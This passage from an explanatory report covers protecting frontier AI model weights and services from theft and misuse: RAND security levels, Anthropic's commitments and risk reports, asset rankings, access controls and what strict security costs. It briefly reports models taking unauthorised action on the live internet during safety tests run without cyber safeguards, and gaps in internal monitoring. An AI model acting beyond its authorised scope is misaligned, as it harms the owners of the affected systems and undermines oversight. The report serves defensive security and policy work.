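| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers | Perhaps five years, probably with government help |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

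They also argued about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A simple calculation suggests that both sides could be right about different kinds of deployment. If weights of size $W$ can leave a system only at rate $b$, copying them takes

$$t = \frac{W}{b}$$

Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. A hundred agents working inside the company, each writing 40 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, send out 16 kilobytes per second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to that rate, copying the weights would take about four years. The national service described earlier would send out about four terabytes of text a day, so a connection large enough for its customers could carry the weights out in half a day. In practice, internal agents would need a somewhat higher limit because they also move code and data,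 but limiting outgoing data would still protect a model much more easily before its public release.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend on one operation, and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in enclaves, each in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only approved and signed code could run there, and large transfers would use encrypted physical media.

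These rules could make training one model across several sites impractical. Cursor's RL system, which sent a few gigabytes of weight changes between sites after each training step, would probably have to work very differently. Current chips are also inadequate. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's processor, and that commercial chipmakers don't design their chips to resist physical attacks. Better hardware takes years to build, so AI developers have to ask for it long before they need it.

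A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that such sites could be built today with proven technology, if operators accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that including security from the start is cheaper than adding it later.

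### What developers promise, and what outsiders find

Anthropic describes its security in unusual detail. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections, which combine security controls with filters that block dangerous requests. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

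In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund conclude that the new policy weakened Anthropic's commitments on future security without lowering any existing protection. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. This argument is weaker for weight security than for pausing, since a developer that loses its weights can also lose its lead. Still, SL4 would slow research, which would put a company that adopted it alone at a real disadvantage.

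Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop them. This scope is narrower than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders, and it leaves out the attackers who would gain most from an unreleased model.

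Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The public version of the report redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the set works.

Williams and Freund reported in early 2026 that eleven other companies had adopted similar safety frameworks, but that none had explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

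Outside review has been limited and sometimes critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's report, and the company could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. Neither review focused on protecting weights from theft.

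Anthropic has placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This could make it easier for reviewers to check security claims, but it also means that more people need vetting.

### Ranking the assets by what their loss gives away

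**Unreleased finished models** should have the strictest protection. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. One unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A thief would get abilities that no open-weight model has and that defenders outside the company have had little chance to prepare for.

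The gap is not always so large. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic described its best internal model, then called Model 2, as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

Employees at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would protect the models from customers and distillers but also make them more valuable to steal. Competitors couldn't learn from a hidden model's answers, so open models might take longer to catch up, and a thief would keep the advantage for longer.

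**Versions without safeguards** come next, mainly because outsiders can get access to them without stealing the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind more blocking filters. Anyone who stole the Fable 5 weights would therefore have Mythos 5, but someone who just wants to use the model without filters needs only an access key to the right server.

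Contractors obtained such a key in April 2026 through a flaw in a data-collection platform. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview and other models for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic also discovered that traffic from its human-feedback contractors had run without biological filters for eleven months. About 50,000 people, vetted only by their employers, had made some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

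Safety testing creates a similar exposure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes incidents in which models broke into real computer systems while running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could test them. In AISI's tests of one challenge, ten of 122 runs involved unauthorised action on the live internet. Nobody had stolen the weights, so isolating the test environment would have helped more than protecting them.

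**Base checkpoints** need less protection than finished models because a thief still has to do the post-training. That may take a skilled company two months, and a small group may never manage it. But a checkpoint from late in RL already has most of the finished model's abilities, so it should get the same protection.

**RL tasks and methods** are less immediately useful to a thief but can stay valuable for longer. To a company with its own base model, they may be worth more than another developer's base checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues include research and software among the assets their standard should protect. But researchers need to share methods to do their jobs, so developers can more easily limit each researcher to part of this knowledge than restrict access to all of it.

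**Scaffold code** needs only ordinary protection, as the limited damage from the Claude Code leak suggests. Passwords or keys stored in the code would be a much bigger loss than the code itself.

The ranking changes over time. RAND points out that securing a copy is pointless once the same weights are public. Expensive security is also harder to justify once an open model is equally capable, so a developer could move its strictest protection to newer models every few months.

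### Controls on a working service

As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can control who uses the model and how. Each control below counters a different kind of misuse.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return and let a developer give vetted specialists more access than the public gets. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. These checks are useful against small groups and ordinary criminals, but weaker against a state or company that can get access through a legitimate customer. They also don't help if a vetted user's key leaks.

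Staged release gives defenders time. When tests showed that Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic held it back from general release and started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to help secure critical software. According to Johnson, the company delayed another model in November 2026 for at least six weeks because its misuse filters were not good enough, and limited its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train its successors.

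Limits on fine-tuning are meant to stop customers from removing a model's refusals or restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out. The developer can inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned model, and refuse to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models.

Volume limits are meant to stop large-scale distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves another model in a high-risk field. But the Chinese companies it accused in February allegedly averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 10,000 per account would have missed most of this traffic. Volume limits therefore depend on identity checks that can link accounts belonging to the same customer.

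Hiding a model's reasoning reduces what a distiller can learn from each answer. Anthropic summarises the model's chain of thought, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases the comments the main model writes between tool calls. To test these defences, the company fine-tuned base models on the altered transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the distilled models gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity than they otherwise would have, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

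Monitoring can detect misuse that no single request reveals. An attacker might ask for each part of a hacking campaign separately, so Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Businesses with confidential data often want Anthropic to keep none of it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. This may satisfy some of these customers, but it would leave investigators with less evidence.

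Developers need to monitor their own use too. Anthropic checked only 0.2 percent of the kind of internal traffic in which its cyber incidents occurred. If requests are sampled independently at that rate, the chance of checking at least one suspicious request is about 18 percent when there are 100 of them and 86 percent when there are 1,000. The monitor will usually miss a short incident, even if it recognises every bad request it sees.

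Withdrawal is the last resort, and it works against any user who depends on the developer's servers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and attempted biological misuse. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Tighter controls may have kept attackers away from those models, but some attackers may also have gone undetected or not needed stronger models.

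None of these controls works once the weights are stolen. Anthropic notes that strong access controls may encourage theft, because they make every other way of getting unrestricted use harder. A developer that strengthens its access controls therefore has more reason to protect its weights.

### Weights first, or several layers?

RAND argues for protecting model weights first because they contain the results of everything expensive in training and are easier to protect than most other assets. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, whereas an engineer can remember a model's architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

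Goemans and colleagues think controls aimed at individual models, including weight security, should be only one part of the defence. They worry about improvements that come from outside the base model, such as better scaffolds, more inference compute, or access to classified data and other restricted material. They propose four additional kinds of control:

- **Systems:** a company whose product is much more capable than the model underneath, such as an advanced coding agent, would test that product for dangerous abilities.
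- **Companies:** rules would apply to an organisation as a whole, so that someone reviews a new scaffold or a longer reasoning mode even when the model hasn't changed.
- **Agents:** AI agents would carry identifiers and have limits on what they can access, which would help people trace harmful actions.
- **Clouds:** computing providers would look for signs of dangerous use, subject to the privacy problems described earlier.

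One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that controls on models remain necessary, but they reply that more people can do serious harm as widely available models improve.

In AISI's tests, a larger budget made the weaker model much more capable but didn't eliminate the frontier model's lead, which supports both the objection and the reply. Weight security protects the frontier's lead over everyone else but doesn't limit capabilities that everyone already has.

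Critics also call the additional controls premature, because thousands of companies build on AI models and new rules could turn into paperwork. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of their proposals may be unworkable, but think waiting until controls on models have failed would be riskier. The proposal for companies seems the most practical, since there are only a few frontier developers, but it can't do much about open-weight models.

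Society needs to be able to withstand misuse of models that have been stolen or openly released. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order. If these companies screen their orders, someone with a dangerous model may still be unable to get the physical material for a pathogen. Fixing software flaws before attackers can find them has a similar effect. These defenses work regardless of how the attacker got the model, but they take time to build, and weight security and staged release can provide some of that time.

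### What tight security costs

Strict security burdens research most. At SL5, staff would have to test and sign all code before running it near the weights, and could no longer move large files between sites quickly. This would slow safety research as well as commercial work, because studying how a model works internally requires direct access to its weights. RAND suggests that better software interfaces would reduce this burden by letting researchers run approved experiments without being able to copy the model.

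Competition could suffer too, because large developers can spread the cost of secure buildings, special hardware and vetted staff over billions of dollars of revenue, while start-ups can't. A legal requirement for SL4 or SL5 would be easier to justify if it applied only to models far ahead of anything publicly available, because few small companies have such models.

Governments could do some of the security work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the NSA help improve software auditing, because a leading laboratory can have billions of lines of code. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and suggest that government vetting may be necessary.

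Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Some redactions are reasonable, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. But "security" can become an excuse for withholding embarrassing information, and a model that never leaves the company gets no testing from independent users. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer can protect the weights closely and still allow independent testing, because evaluators don't need to be able to copy them.

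Strict security is easiest to justify for unreleased finished models and late checkpoints, because relatively few people need to use them and states have the most reason to steal them. SL4 is a sensible minimum for these, and SL5 should be the goal for models that can do much of a laboratory's research. For a model that open-weight competitors will match within months, SL3 and good access controls are probably enough.

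| Asset | State | Rival company | Criminal group | Insider acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased finished model or late checkpoint | Isolated network with hardware limits on outgoing data | Interfaces that prevent copying | SL3 defences and very few copies | Approval by two people |
| Version running without safeguards | Isolated test environment | Access for named users only | Keys that expire quickly | Complete logging |
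| Base checkpoint | Isolated storage | Interfaces that prevent copying | SL3 defences | Approval by two people |
| RL tasks and methods | Staff vetting and separate teams | Strict limits on what contractors can see | Security checks on suppliers | Access only to what the job requires |
| Scaffold code | Control of access to the model | Checks before each software release | Control of access to the model | Code review, with no keys stored in the code |
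| Answers from a working service | Monitoring across many requests | Hidden reasoning and limits on linked accounts | Identity checks and withdrawal of access | The same filters for staff as for customers |
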